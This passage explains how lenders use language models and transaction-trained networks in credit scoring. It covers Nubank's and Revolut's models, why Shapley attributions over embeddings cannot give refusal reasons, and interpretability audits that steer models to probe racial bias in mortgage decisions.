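CredWise, the academic prototype by Tiwari, separates the language model from the decision more fully. Boosted trees produce the score, and SHAP explains it. A routing program sends the reviewer's questions about lending rules to a search of the bank's policy document, those about the loan portfolio to a database, and those about why an applicant looks risky to the risk model and its SHAP values. None of these components can change the score, and a person makes the final decision.

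The reviewer can see whether a statement came from the model, the policy or the database. In Tiwari's tests, the router chose correctly in 43 of 45 cases, the best search method put the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions, and all six database queries worked. But Tiwari checked the complete package for only one applicant, so the tests provide little evidence of how often it would mislead a reviewer.

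This separation becomes weaker if a language model supplies inputs to the score. For example, the model might read a business plan and rate the applicant's prospects as 3 out of 10. The attribution could show how much that rating affected the score but not why the rating was low. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) warn in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that any bias in the language model could pass into the credit decision this way.

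### Networks trained on transaction histories

Bank transactions contain information that a credit file lacks, but lenders usually reduce them to a few named inputs, such as average monthly spending. In *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025), staff of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank describe a network that learns from the transactions directly:

1. It turns each transaction into a short series of codes for the direction of the payment, the size of the amount, the month, the day and the weekday, followed by fragments of the description. This takes 14 codes on average, so the network can read about 146 transactions at once.
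2. It learns to predict the next code from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts words. No repayment records are needed at this stage.
3. After reading a customer's history, it produces a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 1,024 entries in the larger version. These are the learned inputs.
4. A second network combines the embedding with 291 conventional inputs to predict serious late payment. The lender trains both networks together on this task.

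The combined model's AUC was 1.25 percent higher than that of the boosted trees Nubank had been using. If the old AUC was 0.800, for example, the new one would be 0.810. Braithwaite and colleagues describe this as three times the gain from a typical successful upgrade. Nubank uses the model for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people. In a smaller experiment, the conventional, named inputs still contributed more than the inputs learned from transactions. Removing the conventional inputs lowered the AUC by 2.83 percent, while removing the transactions lowered it by 0.96 percent.

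The British financial technology company Revolut reports a larger gain. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users, including payments, trades, messages and movements within the app. The researchers hid some details of these events and trained the network to fill them in. On credit scoring, the largest version had an AUC 12.4 percent higher than Revolut's existing model. Neither company publishes the underlying AUCs, and their baselines differ, so the two gains are not comparable. Revolut's network did much worse than the existing system at detecting money laundering, because it processes each customer's data separately and misses links between accounts.

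Payment companies build similar models for other purposes. *TREASURE* (2025) describes a Visa model that predicts the details of a cardholder's next transaction and detects abnormal behavior. *CADENCE* (2026) reports training a model on six billion card transactions.

### Why a learned input is not a reason

A lender can calculate a Shapley value for each number in an embedding, but the numbers have no names, so a refusal notice could not list "entry 417 too high" as the reason.

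Even the way a score is split among learned inputs is arbitrary. Suppose a score is the sum of two learned inputs, z₁ and z₂. An applicant has z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, and the reference applicant has 0 for both, so the inputs contribute 2 and 1. An equivalent network could instead learn a = z₁ + z₂ and b = z₁ - z₂, and use a as the score. Every applicant's score would stay the same, but this applicant's contributions would be 3 from a and 0 from b.

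The embedding's total contribution does not have this problem, so the lender could report "transaction history" as a reason. That reason is probably too vague, like the "purchasing history" example in the CFPB's withdrawn 2023 circular.

A lender could get more specific reasons by dividing the transactions into groups, such as bill payments, cash withdrawals and gambling, and measuring how much each group contributed to the score, as it would for a credit file. But if the attribution method mixes two customers' transactions, it can create unrealistic histories, such as one person's rent payments combined with another's much lower salary.

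This method would also need far more computing. Nubank scores its customers in about five hours on 60 graphics processors, or roughly 0.01 seconds of processor time per customer. With six groups of transactions and 100 reference customers, explaining one refusal would take 6,400 model runs and about 69 seconds of processor time. Explaining 100,000 refusals would take more than six times as much computing as a full day's scoring. Treating the whole history as one group would need much less computing, because the lender could compute each person's embedding once and reuse it.

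Braithwaite and colleagues report that Nubank could drop 90 percent of the named transaction inputs that the network had made redundant, with no loss of accuracy. This saves engineering work but removes inputs that a refusal notice could have named. The paper does not describe a method for producing refusal reasons.

### Looking inside the networks

Researchers have begun to examine what language models represent internally when they process financial text. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first network's internal numbers into a list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) explains that a person can inspect the few active features more easily than the original numbers. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applied the method to Google's Gemma models and found a feature labeled as the seriousness, credit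 or financial risk of an entity. The label came from artificially activating the feature and prompting the model to describe the result, so the label itself needs checking.

Tripathy and Buckmann tested Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved both groups equally often, but its internal activations differed between them. By adding a multiple of the average difference to the activations in the middle of the network, the researchers could reverse nearly all the decisions they targeted. This worked much better in one direction than the other, and the stronger direction was reversed in a second model, Qwen2.5.

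The experiment shows that the model's internal information about race can change a decision, but the added differences were 5 to 40 times the average. The equal approval rates suggest that this information normally does not change decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to trace the difference to particular features with sparse autoencoders, but did not succeed. An auditor using these methods could therefore learn that a model distinguishes applicants by race, but not which features to correct.
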